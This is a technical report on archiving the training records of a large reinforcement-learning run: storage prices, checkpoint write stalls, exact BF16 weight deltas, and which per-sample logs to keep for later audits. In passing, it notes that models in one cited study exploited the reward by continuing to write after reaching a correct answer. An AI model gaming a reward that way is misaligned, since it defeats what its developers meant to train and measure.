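| Weights at every step | $2.06 million | $88,500 |
| Full states at every step | $12.3 million | $531,000 |

Storage class and the interval between saves both affect the price more than whether a developer saves weights or full states. Keeping a snapshot of the weights every 50 steps costs less than $2,000 a year in archive storage, so the price of storage is a weak reason to keep nothing. Keeping full states at every step would cost 300 times as much in the same storage class.

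Under the terms of AWS's *Amazon S3*, a customer who deletes a file before the minimum period ends still pays for the remaining days. For Deep Archive, this makes the minimum charge about $5.50 per terabyte. Standard storage costs that much in eight days, so Deep Archive is cheaper even for a checkpoint that the developer expects to delete after a month, as long as nobody needs to read it before then.

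To read archived data, the customer pays a retrieval fee and the Standard storage rate for a temporary copy, on top of the usual charge for the archived original. If an auditor wants 20 weights snapshots (40 TB) for a month, retrieval costs about $93 by the slowest method, and the temporary copies cost about $857. Both amounts are small compared with the price of the accelerators needed to run the auditor's tests on a trillion-parameter model.

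Moving data to another region is more expensive. In one AWS pricing example, a transfer between Oregon and Northern Virginia costs $0.02 per binary gigabyte, or $18.63 per decimal terabyte, the same as 20 months of Deep Archive storage. Jiang and colleagues report that moving one trillion-parameter checkpoint between two AWS regions through object storage takes 87.5 minutes. Moving 4,000 of them one after another would take 243 days, though a developer could send several at once. Making a second copy of only every fiftieth checkpoint would be much easier to manage.

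Tape replaces most of the monthly charge with an up-front purchase. An LTO-9 cartridge, from a recent generation of the standard tape format, holds 18 TB before compression, enough for one full training state of 12 TB. Saving the weights at every step would fill 445 cartridges, and saving the full state at every step would fill 2,667. A drive writes about 400 MB per second, so one full state takes over eight hours. Tape is hard to compare with cloud storage on price because its cost per terabyte depends on how fully the owner uses the drives and robotic library, and on who maintains them. It suits a developer that already runs a tape library better than one that would buy a library for a single archive.

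Cloud list prices also react slowly to the hardware market. The headline rate for S3 Standard has been $0.023 per gigabyte since a price cut in December 2016, though drive prices have both risen and fallen since then. A shortage of drives or memory in 2026 would therefore raise costs for developers that buy their own disks well before it affected that rate. Training clusters need fast local drives whatever storage the archive uses, so a shortage would also raise the cost of the drives where checkpoints are first written.

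### The cost of writing

Saving a checkpoint can cost more than storing it, because the accelerators may sit idle during the save. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides a save into two phases. In the first, the trainer copies the state from the accelerators to ordinary memory. Training normally pauses during this phase, because an update partway through would leave the copy with some weights from one step and some from the next. In the second phase, the software writes the copy to disk. A synchronous save pauses training for both phases, while an asynchronous save lets training continue during the second.

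In Verma's measurements on a 30-billion-parameter model, a step that normally took about 735 seconds took 965 when it included a save, which is 31% longer. Verma puts the save itself at about 770 seconds, but the step grew by only about 230, so either most of the save overlapped with the step or one of the figures describes something else. Verma's network storage accepted about 50 MB per second, so writing a 2 TB snapshot to it would take 11 hours and a 12 TB state nearly three days. Verma recommends writing to fast local drives first and copying to network storage in the background.

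NVIDIA's estimate of the cost is the most alarming: synchronous saves of a 405-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs waste over $200,000 of accelerator time a month. But NVIDIA is promoting a compression library, and its assumptions are close to a worst case. It assumes that the whole cluster saves 4,529 GB every half hour to storage that writes 5 GB per second. Each save takes 15 minutes, so the GPUs would be idle half the time. A competent team would not accept that for long, and storage ten times faster would cut the estimate to about $20,000 a month.

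Stalling GPUs to write a checkpoint can cost more than storing it. Suppose the hypothetical run uses 1,024 GPUs at NVIDIA's price of $4.40 per GPU-hour, or about $4,500 an hour. Writing a 12 TB state at 5 GB per second would stall them for 40 minutes and waste $3,000. At 100 GB per second, the stall would last two minutes and cost $150, which is still more than a year of Deep Archive storage for the same file.

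Sharded saving is faster because every accelerator writes its own part of the state in parallel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that saving a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 30 to 60 seconds with a plain synchronous save and 5 to 10 seconds with a sharded one. It puts the pause for an asynchronous save at under a second.

That last figure depends heavily on the software. For a one-billion-parameter model on a single older GPU, Zhang and colleagues recorded stalls of up to 36.8 seconds with a standard synchronous save and 12.2 seconds with PyTorch's asynchronous save. Their own asynchronous version, which copies to memory faster, cut this to 1.3 seconds.

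GoCkpt's main method reduced the pause in training to less than half a second. It splits the state into parts and copies one part during each of several training steps. Because the parts come from different steps, it also copies the gradients, which the CPU uses to bring the older parts up to date. The saved state then matches a single step, as an archive needs. A developer relying on it for exact replay should first check that the CPU's arithmetic gives the same bits as the accelerator's.

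An asynchronous save keeps a copy in memory until it is written to disk, and the software may allow only one write at a time. In NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel, a save cannot start until the previous one finishes. If each step of the hypothetical run took 20 minutes and every step were saved, the storage would have to sustain 10 GB per second for full states, or 1.7 GB per second for weights alone. Either rate is feasible for a large cluster, but the saves would compete with everything else that uses the same storage.

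Saving a snapshot of the weights adds even less overhead in reinforcement learning, because the trainer already has to send the new weights to the machines that generate samples. During this transfer, Yao and He copied some of the weights into spare memory buffers and had background threads write them to disk. This reduced the training delay caused by the weight export from 236 seconds to 32. Saving the full state to local drives took another 70 seconds, so the complete checkpoint delayed training by 102 seconds, down from 307.

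Steps in that run averaged 1,344 seconds. At the same saving speed, saving only the weights at every step would slow training by about 2.4%, and saving both records at every step would slow it by 7.6%. At the run's actual interval of 15 steps, the slowdown was about 0.5%. These percentages are based on a single save in a short run on four machines, but they suggest that a developer can save weights far more often than common trainers do by default without slowing training much.

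Sun and colleagues tested the extreme case with LayerCheck, a system that considers a save after every iteration. It tracks the accumulated change in each layer since that layer was last written to disk, and writes the layer's weights and optimizer moments once the change passes a threshold, usually around 0.1% of the typical weight. It also writes any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. In fine-tuning runs on three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, using one server with eight GPUs, LayerCheck added 11.7% to 20.0% to the training time. For the largest model, it wrote 1.2 TB over the run, while full saves at all 1,692 steps would have taken 180 TB.

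After a crash, LayerCheck assembles a model from the latest saved version of each layer, even though these versions come from different steps. This works well for recovery. After three simulated failures, the final loss was within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's. But it is a serious drawback for an audit, because the assembled model never existed during training. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the restored state was on average 106 steps out of date. An auditor who found an unwanted behavior in such a mixture could not be confident that the real model had it at that step, because the mixing itself might have caused it.

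Large runs already write many of these checkpoints to protect against crashes. Zhang and colleagues derive the interval that wastes the least training time, which in seconds is

√(2 × time lost per save × average time between failures)

Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, according to figures NVIDIA cites. If a save takes 100 seconds, the formula gives an interval of 24 minutes at that failure rate, or roughly one step of Yao and He's run. With a failure every three days, it gives two hours. A developer on a large, failure-prone cluster therefore has good reason to save at almost every long step, even without audits. Training already includes the stall for those checkpoints, so keeping them adds only the cost of copying and storage.

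### Keeping old checkpoints usable

A stored checkpoint is of little use if nobody can load it. During training, the software splits the model's tensors across accelerators based on how many there are and how they divide the work. Anyone who reopens the checkpoint years later will probably have different hardware and need a different split. PyTorch's distributed checkpoint format can rearrange the pieces during loading, and NVIDIA supports resuming under a different parallel layout.

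The Hugging Face format is a good choice for weight snapshots. Jiang and colleagues call its tensor names and positions canonical because training and serving software can already translate to and from them. In two large models they examined, fixed rules for rearranging values covered more than 96% of the weight bytes. The rest, including the attention and embedding tensors, needed more complex conversion.

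That conversion code belongs in the archive. Yao and He's exporter had to rename parameters, undo the placement of experts across the GPUs, and stack the 512 experts of each layer back in order. An expert is one of many blocks in a layer, of which the model uses only a few for each token. Without the code or a record of the placement, a later reader would have all the parameters but might not know which expert each one belonged to.

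Conversion can also reduce the precision of the weights. NVIDIA's tool normally converts each tensor back to the number format of the original model, so a weight that training saved in 32 bits may come out in 16. This is harmless for running the model but loses information needed to resume training exactly. A developer should keep the original full state rather than replace it with the converted weights.

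Some checkpoints are incomplete when archived. When NeMo AutoModel writes to object storage, the random-number state and data position remain on the training machine, so NVIDIA recommends a local or shared file system for anyone who needs a portable, exact resume. Yao and He left their frozen lookup table, about 100 GB, out of the full checkpoint because it never changes, so anyone restoring the checkpoint later will need a separate copy of the table. Their weight exports also link to files outside the checkpoint directory, and a copying tool that ignores links would miss those files.

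An interrupted save is another hazard. NeMo AutoModel marks a checkpoint as in progress until it has written every component, and it skips marked directories when it resumes. An archiving script should skip them too. With asynchronous saves, a checkpoint can stay marked even after all its files are on disk, if the job stops before the software publishes the checkpoint. The marker doesn't work on object storage, where the developer needs another way to tell when a save is complete.

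Old files also depend on old software. Keeping a container image with the exact training code and libraries removes much of the guesswork, and the image is small next to a 12 TB state. The file format matters too. Safetensors, the format that Hugging Face tools favour, holds no executable Python code, whereas PyTorch's older files can require the original Python classes to load. Compression adds another dependency. NVIDIA's best-performing method is specific to its GPUs, while the widely used Zstandard also runs on ordinary processors. Zstandard shrinks BF16 weights by a factor of about 1.27, compared with 1.47 for NVIDIA's method, which is a reasonable trade-off for files that people may want to open in ten years.

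Checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, show whether stored bytes have changed. The trainer should compute them before the first copy, since checksums made afterwards would not reveal damage that occurred during copying. AWS charges about €0.0034 per binary gigabyte to recompute them in its European cloud, which comes to €6.40 for one weights snapshot and about €25,600 for snapshots of every step. Checking a random tenth of the larger archive each year would cost about €2,560 and still reveal widespread damage.

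The archive also needs an index that links each checkpoint to its run, step, code version, configuration, checksum and location. The step number is not enough to identify a checkpoint, because if a developer goes back to step 400 after a fault and trains forward again, there will be two different models for step 450, only one of which led to the finished product. NeMo AutoModel does not overwrite a published checkpoint in this situation, and NVIDIA suggests deleting the old directory or saving to a new one. For later study, it is better to save to a new directory and record in the index where the two branches split.

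Only a test restore shows that all of this works together. Yao and He resumed from a checkpoint saved during their live run and reproduced its next step, which is a very strong test of a full state. Repeating that test for the hypothetical run would require much of its training cluster. A 2 TB weights snapshot is easier to test, but it is still too large for one of Yao and He's eight-GPU machines, which has about 1.5 TB of accelerator memory.

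The tester can load the snapshot, feed it a few archived samples, and compare its token probabilities with those recorded when the model generated them. Small differences are normal, so the test needs a tolerance. Yao and He, for example, found that two implementations of their model often chose different experts for the same token. Since a fault in the format or the conversion code is likely to affect every checkpoint made with it, testing one snapshot from each software version covers much of the risk. The best time to test is before the training cluster is reassigned, while the people who wrote the code can still fix it and save the checkpoint again.

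## Storing only the weights that changed

Saving the weights at every step of the hypothetical run would take 8 PB. In reinforcement learning, however, about 99% of a model's BF16 values usually stay exactly the same from one step to the next. A developer can therefore save a full snapshot occasionally and, for the steps in between, a delta that holds only the values that changed.

### Why most updates disappear in rounding

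BF16 has 8 significant bits, so it has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart just above 1 and 0.000061 apart near 0.01. The trainer rounds the 32-bit master weights to BF16 before running the model, so an update changes the BF16 value only if it moves the master weight past the midpoint between two neighbouring values.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a single update changes the stored weight only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. Updates in reinforcement learning are much smaller than that. Adam divides the average recent gradient by its typical size, so each update is close to the learning rate, however large the gradient is. At the paper's learning rate of 0.000003, an update to a weight of 0.01 is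 about 13 times too small to change it.

The updates still accumulate in the master weight. Suppose a master weight starts exactly on a BF16 value near 0.01, and every update adds 0.000003.

| Updates so far | 32-bit master weight | BF16 weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01000977 | 0.01000977 |
| 1 | 0.01001277 | 0.01000977 |
| 10 | 0.01003977 | 0.01000977 |
| 11 | 0.01004277 | 0.01007080 |

The midpoint is 0.01004028, so the BF16 weight stays the same for ten updates and changes on the eleventh. The rule of thumb gives 13 because it slightly overstates the threshold for this weight. Real updates often reverse direction and partly cancel. Miahi and Belilovsky estimated from the sizes of the weights alone that 2–5% of BF16 values would change at each step, but measured about 1%.

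Training can therefore update most of a model's weights even when few of their BF16 values change. In the same experiments, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at every step. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats within one GRPO run. A typical step changed 99.5% of the 32-bit weights, 2.4% of the values in FP16 (a 16-bit format more precise than BF16), 0.61% in BF16 and 0.07% in the coarser FP8.

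*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch between the sizes of weights and updates in Qwen3-8B. Two thirds of the weights were between 0.01 and 0.1 in size, while 83% of the one-step updates were between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Only 1.27% of the weights that changed in 32-bit precision also changed in BF16.

### Measured change rates

| Source | Model | Algorithm | Learning rate | BF16 values changed per step |
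|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Six open models | GRPO | 0.000001 | 0.6–1.2% in the first five steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 and 235 billion parameters | GRPO | 0.000001 | About 2% in steps 6–15 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and asynchronous and agentic variants | Default of the slime library | 0.60–0.70% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Five models, 0.5–7 billion | GRPO | 0.000003 | About 1% |
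| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | GRPO, RLOO, OPO | Around 0.000001 | 0.93–1.06% |

The choice of algorithm has little effect on the share of weights that change, but that share varies more than the headline figure of 99% unchanged suggests. Ruan and colleagues also measured 1.85% in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.56% in Llama3-8B. Two groups measured about 0.6% and 2% on closely related 30-billion-parameter models. The rate can also change during a run. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, it peaked at about 2% near step 20, when the learning rate reached its full value, and then fell. A developer planning an archive should measure the rate on its own model and allow for 2% until it has.

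These figures all come from runs that used Adam or a closely related optimizer. Miahi and Belilovsky warn that the pattern may not hold for other optimizers, such as Muon, which Yao and He used for the large run described earlier. Training entirely in 32 bits removes the effect, because there is no rounding to hide the updates.

Over many steps, the share of weights that differ grows more slowly than 1% a step would suggest, because weights near a rounding boundary can cross it and come back, and the same positions tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update in one of Hu and colleagues' runs, roughly three quarters of the changed positions had already changed before. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2% of values differed between versions 8 steps apart, and fewer than 3% between versions 32 steps apart. They also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed a much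 larger share, 5–30% of parameters, between widely spaced checkpoints.

Supervised fine-tuning should change far more values at each step, because it usually has a higher learning rate. At ten times the rate in the example above, the weight near 0.01 would change about every second step. Pretraining uses even higher rates. *BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 15% of the values in GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, changed between steps 500 and 501 of pretraining. If a post-training round begins with supervised fine-tuning, the simplest course is to save a full snapshot when that stage ends and record deltas from there.

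### Making a delta

To find the changes, the trainer needs a copy of the previous BF16 weights. Jiang and colleagues keep this copy in ordinary memory, so it takes no space on the accelerators. It was 3–4% larger than the model, or about 36 GB for each of 32 accelerators training a 550-billion-parameter model. Their software compares the stored bits of every value, so it detects even a zero that changes sign, which an ordinary numerical comparison would miss.

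Checkpoints have to be compared value by value, because skipping unchanged tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up a model) or layers would save very little. Hu and colleagues found that only 5–6% of tensors had no changes in a typical step. Even in a model divided into experts, 98% of the expert tensors changed at every one of ten consecutive steps.

The software then records where the changes are. A plain position number takes 4 bytes, twice as much as the BF16 value. Since the positions are in ascending order, the file can hold the gaps between them instead. With 1% of values changed, the average gap is 100, and a gap below 128 fits in one byte. Storing gaps reduced Ruan and colleagues' delta for Qwen3-8B from 414 MB to 202 MB. The full weights take 15.6 GB.

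The file can store each new value either in full, as an overwrite, or as an XOR mask, which has a 1 for each bit that changed. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a weight changes from 0.50390625 to 0.5078125. Their stored bits differ only in the last two places, where 01 becomes 10, so the mask is fourteen zeros followed by 11. Small updates mostly produce masks like this, and long runs of zeros compress well. In tests where 3% or 5% of the values changed, mixing XOR masks with overwrites produced files 38–40% smaller than overwrites alone.

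A general-purpose compressor then shrinks the file further. Miahi and Belilovsky recommend the fastest setting of Zstandard, which compressed their deltas as well as gzip did and was 38 times faster. Deltas are quick enough to make at every step of a large run. Jiang and colleagues took about 20 seconds to make one for a model with 235 billion parameters, whereas a step in the hypothetical run might take 20 minutes.

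Lastly, the software checks that the delta produces the correct weights. Miahi and Belilovsky put a checksum of the complete updated weights in each file. The receiver applies the changes, computes its own checksum and rejects the delta if the two don't match. A checksum of the file alone would detect damage to the file, but not a delta applied to the wrong version of the weights. In a 500-step test, Hu and colleagues compared the rebuilt weights with a full copy at every update and found every bit identical.

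### Why subtraction is risky

If a checkpoint stores the difference between a weight's old and new values, adding that difference to the old value doesn't always give the new one, because computers round the result of each operation.

Suppose weights are stored as decimals with three significant digits, and one changes from 1.00 to 0.00123. The difference is −0.99877, which rounds to −0.999. Adding that to 1.00 gives 0.001, losing the last two digits. In BF16, subtracting two values of the same sign is exact if neither is more than twice the other in magnitude, so most small updates would be recovered exactly. Errors come mainly from weights so close to zero that one update changes their sign or shrinks them to less than half their size. These are rare, but even one in a million would mean a million wrong values in a trillion-parameter model, and later deltas would be added to those wrong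 values.

Ruan and colleagues describe their format as lossless, but their software adds each change to the old weight, and Jiang and colleagues class it with the systems that rebuild weights by arithmetic. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, rewards closely tracked those of a run that sent the full weights. This is good evidence that the method works for training, but not that it reproduces every bit of the weights. For an archive, overwrites or XOR masks are safer and cost little more.

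### An archive of snapshots and deltas

All four systems are designed to send new weights quickly to the machines that generate samples. The same deltas could also serve as a long-term archive, but this is an inference from how the systems work. If a transfer fails during training, the trainer still has the weights and can send them again, but a reader who finds a damaged archive file five years later has no such source.

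AuroraRL comes closest to an archive. Its trainer writes each step's delta to a permanent, numbered file, with an integrity hash and the number of the version it applies to. It also periodically saves the full weights. A machine that has missed several steps applies the missing deltas in order. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has used a similar design for a model of about a trillion parameters. According to Hu and colleagues, its sampling clusters rebuilt the weights from a shared chain of deltas in ordinary cloud storage. A developer with a system like these already writes most of the files an archive needs, and only has to stop deleting them.

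For the hypothetical run, an archive could hold a full snapshot every 100 steps and a delta for every step.

| Files | Number | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights snapshots | 40 | 2 TB | 80 TB |
| Deltas | 4,000 | 40 GB | 160 TB |
| Whole archive | | | 240 TB |

Storing only the changed weights at every step takes 240 TB, which is 3% of the 8 PB needed for full snapshots at every step. It takes 50% more space than the 160 TB needed for full snapshots every 50 steps, but keeps 50 times as many versions of the model.

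The 40 GB figure depends on the change rate and the encoding. Hu and colleagues estimate that their compressed format needs 3.2 bytes per changed value, so 40 GB would cover a change rate of 1.25%. Jiang and colleagues' stress tests work out at about 1.6 bytes per changed value, which would let 40 GB cover 2.5%. Scaled up by model size, the Qwen3-8B delta would be about 26 GB, and the deltas in Miahi and Belilovsky's live run with a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 108 MB, would be about 15 GB. The 40 GB estimate therefore has some margin and should hold even if each step contains several optimizer updates.

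To rebuild a version, a reader loads the snapshot before it and applies each delta in turn. On average that means reading about 50 deltas, or another 2 TB. One corrupt delta can make later versions unrecoverable, up to the next snapshot. If the archive has snapshots at steps 400 and 500 and the delta for step 430 is corrupt, then with overwrites the reader can rebuild steps 400 to 429 but loses the 70 versions from 430 to 499. Skipping the corrupt delta and applying the rest would mix old and new weights, as LayerCheck does after a crash.

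XOR masks could avoid this problem because applying a mask twice restores the original bits. That is a hazard during training, where a duplicate delivery would undo an update, but in an archive it lets the reader work backwards as well. From the snapshot at step 500, the reader could undo the deltas one at a time and recover every version back to step 430. A single corrupt delta would then lose no versions, though two in the same stretch would still lose the versions between them. This works only if the file uses masks for every change. Jiang and colleagues need some overwrites because the receiving software transforms certain values as it loads them, but an archive that compares snapshots in one fixed format wouldn't need them.

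Another option is to compute each delta against the last full snapshot, as Peng and colleagues do. A corrupt delta then affects only its own version, but the deltas get larger as training moves further from the snapshot. Based on Miahi and Belilovsky's figures, a delta computed 32 steps after the snapshot could be up to three times as large as a one-step delta. A second copy of the chained archive would take another 240 TB but protect against more kinds of loss, including damage to the snapshots.

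The developer can also check the archive above while training is still running. Applying all 100 deltas to the step 400 snapshot should reproduce the step 500 snapshot bit for bit. If it doesn't, the developer can find the fault while the original weights may still exist. This check requires a delta for step 500, which would otherwise be redundant because the archive has a full snapshot of that step. The 40 extra deltas of this kind take up only 1.6 TB.

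### What deltas leave out

An auditor can run and test models saved as deltas, but can't resume training from them exactly. That would also require the master weights and optimizer moments. Most master weights change at every step. Hu and colleagues found changes in more than 99.4% of them in all five settings, and Ruan and colleagues found changes in 85% in Qwen3-8B. The optimizer moments are running averages, so almost all of them change at each step too. A delta of the full training state would therefore be nearly as large as the state itself.

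Training resumed from the BF16 weights alone would lose any accumulated updates, such as the first ten in the worked example. A developer who wants to resume training exactly must also save some full training states, at 12 TB each, and can use deltas for the versions in between.

### Lossy compression

Compression that discards some precision could shrink those full states. BitSnap, which Peng and colleagues built for pretraining, treats the two parts of a checkpoint differently. It stores the changed 16-bit weights without loss, using one bit per weight to mark whether it changed, followed by the new values. The marks alone take a sixteenth of the space of the full weights, so the reported 16-fold compression is the most this method can achieve. When 15% of values change, the compression is a little under fivefold. The method is a poor choice for reinforcement learning, because at a 1% change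 rate each delta in the hypothetical run would take 145 GB. It becomes competitive with a list of gaps when more than about one value in eight changes, so it may suit supervised fine-tuning.

BitSnap halves the size of the optimizer state by storing it less precisely. It sorts the values into clusters and replaces each value with the nearest of 256 levels within its cluster. The weights remain exact, so an auditor's tests of the saved model would give the same results. But training resumed from the approximate optimizer state would differ slightly from the original run, so the auditor couldn't treat the result as a copy.

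Some methods save more space by also discarding part of the weights. Peng and colleagues cite one with reported compression of up to 70 times, but they warn that the loss can jump when training resumes from such a checkpoint and may take hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. A developer who keeps checkpoints only for crash recovery might accept that risk.

Even a much smaller loss in the weights can matter for an audit. One step of reinforcement learning typically changes about 1% of the BF16 values, most of them by a single rounding step. A lossy format that shifts many more values, or shifts them further, could hide the difference between step 429 and step 430, or create a difference in behaviour that the real models did not have. Exact deltas are already 50 times smaller than full snapshots, so there is little reason to take that risk with the weights.

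## Volume of generated and rejected samples

For the hypothetical run, an archive of every version of the weights takes 240 TB. The text that the model wrote during the same run takes about a hundredth of that. Its size is

steps × prompts per step × samples per prompt × tokens per sample × bytes per token

The run's 32.8 million samples, at 20,000 tokens each, contain 655 billion tokens. A token of English text averages about 4 bytes, so the text takes 2.6 TB, compared with 2 TB for one snapshot of the weights. A developer can also store each token as a 4-byte number, which the tokenizer can turn back into text, along with another 4 bytes for the probability the model gave that token. This takes 5.2 TB, which costs about $58 a year to store at the Deep Archive price.

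Generating the samples costs far more than keeping them. On the 1,024-GPU cluster assumed earlier, $58 pays for 46 seconds. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 estimates that it used about five times as much compute to generate responses as to train on them for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. A developer who deletes the samples therefore discards what most of that compute produced.

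### Comparison with published runs

*Qwen-CUA* (Bai, Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 397-billion-parameter model that takes screenshots as input and operates a computer with mouse and keyboard actions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes much smaller experiments that train models to solve mazes. The totals below assume that the batch sizes in the maze experiments count prompts.

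| Run | Samples per prompt | Prompts per step | Steps | Samples generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical run | 16 | 512 | 4,000 | 32.8 million |
| *Qwen-CUA*, final run | 20 | 128 | 1,000 | 2.6 million |
| Mazes, largest setting | 128 | 256 | 9,000 | 295 million |
| Mazes, cheaper setting | 128 | 32 | 20,000 | 82 million |

The hypothetical run is large for a language model, but its dimensions are within the range of published runs. Ai2 first trained its 32-billion-parameter model for 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300. The maze experiments generated up to nine times as many samples as the hypothetical run, but the path through a small maze is short, so archiving them could still take less storage.

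The average response in *Olmo 3* was 14,628 tokens. At that length, the hypothetical archive would shrink from 2.6 TB to 1.9 TB. Output length varies much more among agents. In tests, Qwen-CUA wrote an average of 3,606 tokens per task on OSWorld-Verified, a set of everyday desktop tasks, and 244,626 on the longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0. At the higher figure, the hypothetical run's text would take 32 TB. Training samples were probably shorter, because the Qwen team stopped training episodes after 100 turns, while the OSWorld 2.0 tasks averaged 219.

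Failed attempts also tend to be longer. On OSWorld 2.0, the average falls to 161,445 tokens if only attempts that earned some credit are included. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) found a larger difference in logs from teams of software-engineering agents, where the median failed run used 78,523 tokens and the median successful run used 11,586. If half the runs failed and every run had the median length for its outcome, the failed runs would contain 87% of the tokens. Deleting rejected samples could therefore shrink an archive considerably but would save very little money.

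A developer should count every sample generated, including those that never reach the trainer. The Qwen team generated 20 trajectories per prompt and used up to 16 valid ones, leaving at least 512,000 unused over the run. According to *Olmo 3*, DAPO, a method that replaces groups whose samples all receive the same score, originally generated samples for three times as many prompts as each batch needed. At that ratio, the hypothetical run's text would grow to 7.9 TB.

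Developers also discard samples they generate before reinforcement learning begins, when they run the current model on each prompt to see how hard it is. Ai2 generated eight responses per prompt for its 7-billion-parameter model, or about 840,000 for the 104,869 prompts in the final training set alone, and used them only to choose prompts. *S²R* (2025), which trained models to check and correct their own answers, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also select prompts by success rate.

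| Source | Success rates at which a prompt stays in |
|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion parameters | 0% to 62.5% |
| *S²R*, most stable setting | 10% to 70% |
| *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* | 12.5% to 75% |
| *Qwen-CUA* | 12.5% to 87.5% |

All four rules remove prompts that the model always solves, but they differ on prompts it never solves. Ai2 keeps them, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* defers them, and the other two drop them.

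Developers also filter individual answers. *S²R* discards trajectories that continue after the model has reached and confirmed a correct answer, because models can exploit the reward by writing more. For the synthetic maths data in *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), Ai2 kept only prompts and completions where the model reached a majority vote over five attempts. Readers can't work out from such thresholds what share of answers passed, so the developer has to log the count.

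### What makes samples expensive

Plain text is cheap to store, but some of the data that can be kept with it is not. The table gives estimates for all 655 billion tokens, based on a few assumptions.

| Record | Assumption | Bytes per token | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | English prose or code | 4 | 2.6 TB |
| Token numbers and one probability | 4 bytes each | 8 | 5.2 TB |
| The 20 likeliest tokens | 6 bytes per candidate | 120 | 79 TB |
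| Expert-routing record | 60 layers, 8 experts in each, 2 bytes per choice | 960 | 629 TB |
| Screenshots | One 300 KB image per 250 tokens | 1,200 | 786 TB |
| Full probability distribution | 150,000 possible tokens, 2 bytes each | 300,000 | 197 PB |

A full probability distribution is hardly ever worth storing, because it takes 75,000 times as much space as the text and a developer who has the weights for every step can recompute it for any sample. Expert-routing records, which list the experts that processed each token, are harder to recompute exactly, since two implementations of the same model can choose different experts for the same token. The records would take more than twice as much space as the whole weights archive, so a developer might keep them only for selected steps.

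The screenshot estimate applies to a run consisting only of computer-use tasks. It uses a guessed image size and the 253 tokens per turn that Qwen-CUA averaged on OSWorld-Verified. With images of that size, the 2.6 million trajectories in the team's final run would need at most 77 TB, even if every one lasted 100 turns. Storing that in Deep Archive would cost about $850 a year.

The team trained on overlapping slices of each long trajectory and replaced older screenshots with a placeholder. Saving every slice would store much of the text several times. Saving the trajectory once, with all its images, and recording where each slice began and ended takes less storage.

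The size of tool outputs and sandbox states depends heavily on the task. The reward for Qwen-CUA depends only on the final state of the computer, so regrading an old trajectory requires that state or enough information to rebuild it. If each sample in the hypothetical run changed 1 MB of files, saving the changes would take 33 TB, while saving a full 1 GB disk for each sample would take 33 PB. Since all attempts at a task start from the same disk image, the developer can save that image once and keep only the changes from each attempt.

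Public logs give a rough check on these estimates. Masters and colleagues converted several into a common format. Each run of τ-bench, a tool-use benchmark, took up 91 KB, and each run of the software-engineering teams took up about 4 MB. Storing 32.8 million samples would need 3 TB at the τ-bench size or 132 TB at the software-engineering size.

When a run has several agents, the developer must also record what each one saw. In the organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained, up to nine agents shared a message board, and an agent could receive a channel's posts in full, as snippets or not at all. Posts arrived only at the start of the recipient's next turn. A log of the board alone wouldn't show whether an agent had read a warning before it acted.

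### What to record for each sample

| Field | Bytes per sample | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, sampling settings and model version, by reference | 200 | 7 GB |
| Exact token numbers | 80,000 | 2.6 TB |
| Probability of each token | 80,000 | 2.6 TB |
| Exact text given to the grader | 80,000 | 2.6 TB |
| Score and its components, grader version, written reason | 4,000 | 131 GB |
| Filter decision, with the rule and reason | 100 | 3 GB |
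| Updates that used the sample | 100 | 3 GB |

The full record takes 8 TB before compression. The filter's decision and the list of updates, which are easy to leave out, add almost nothing to that size. The grader's input mostly repeats the sample, so it should compress well.

Each sample's record should note the token at which each model version took over, not just a step number. Ai2 loads new weights into its generators while they are still producing responses, so several versions of the model can contribute to one response. The record should also name the model, because a developer may take samples from a model other than the one being trained. For its preference data, Ai2 generated the chosen answers with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answers with a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter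 development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

Storing token IDs is safer than storing text because retokenizing the text may produce different tokens. Masters and colleagues cite a bug in verl, reproduced by six users, in which the trainer inserted an empty reasoning block that the model had not written. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, the insertions shifted the positions used for training by tens of tokens.

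The entry for updates should cover parts of a sample as well as the whole. The Qwen team excluded segments from training when the original token probabilities were missing, so only part of a trajectory might directly affect the model.

### Rollout Cards

Rollout cards, a format that Masters and colleagues proposed in May 2026, already have a place for most of these fields. They designed the cards for publishing agent evaluations, but the same structure would suit a training archive. Each card contains a manifest and five logs, which cover events, tasks, dependencies between tasks, annotations and state changes. Events include model outputs and tool results, each with the model version. Large items go in a separate folder. Corrections are added as new rows, so the original entries remain readable.

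Each reported score comes with a "drops manifest" that lists the data the scoring program read, the runs it excluded, and the details it merged or ignored. If a score covers only completed runs, the manifest shows that the program left out the crashed ones. A training filter could write the same kind of manifest for every batch.

The proposal followed an audit of 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Masters and colleagues counted 31 cases in which the code dropped failures without a visible count, 11 in which it included them in the score, and 9 in which it logged them elsewhere.

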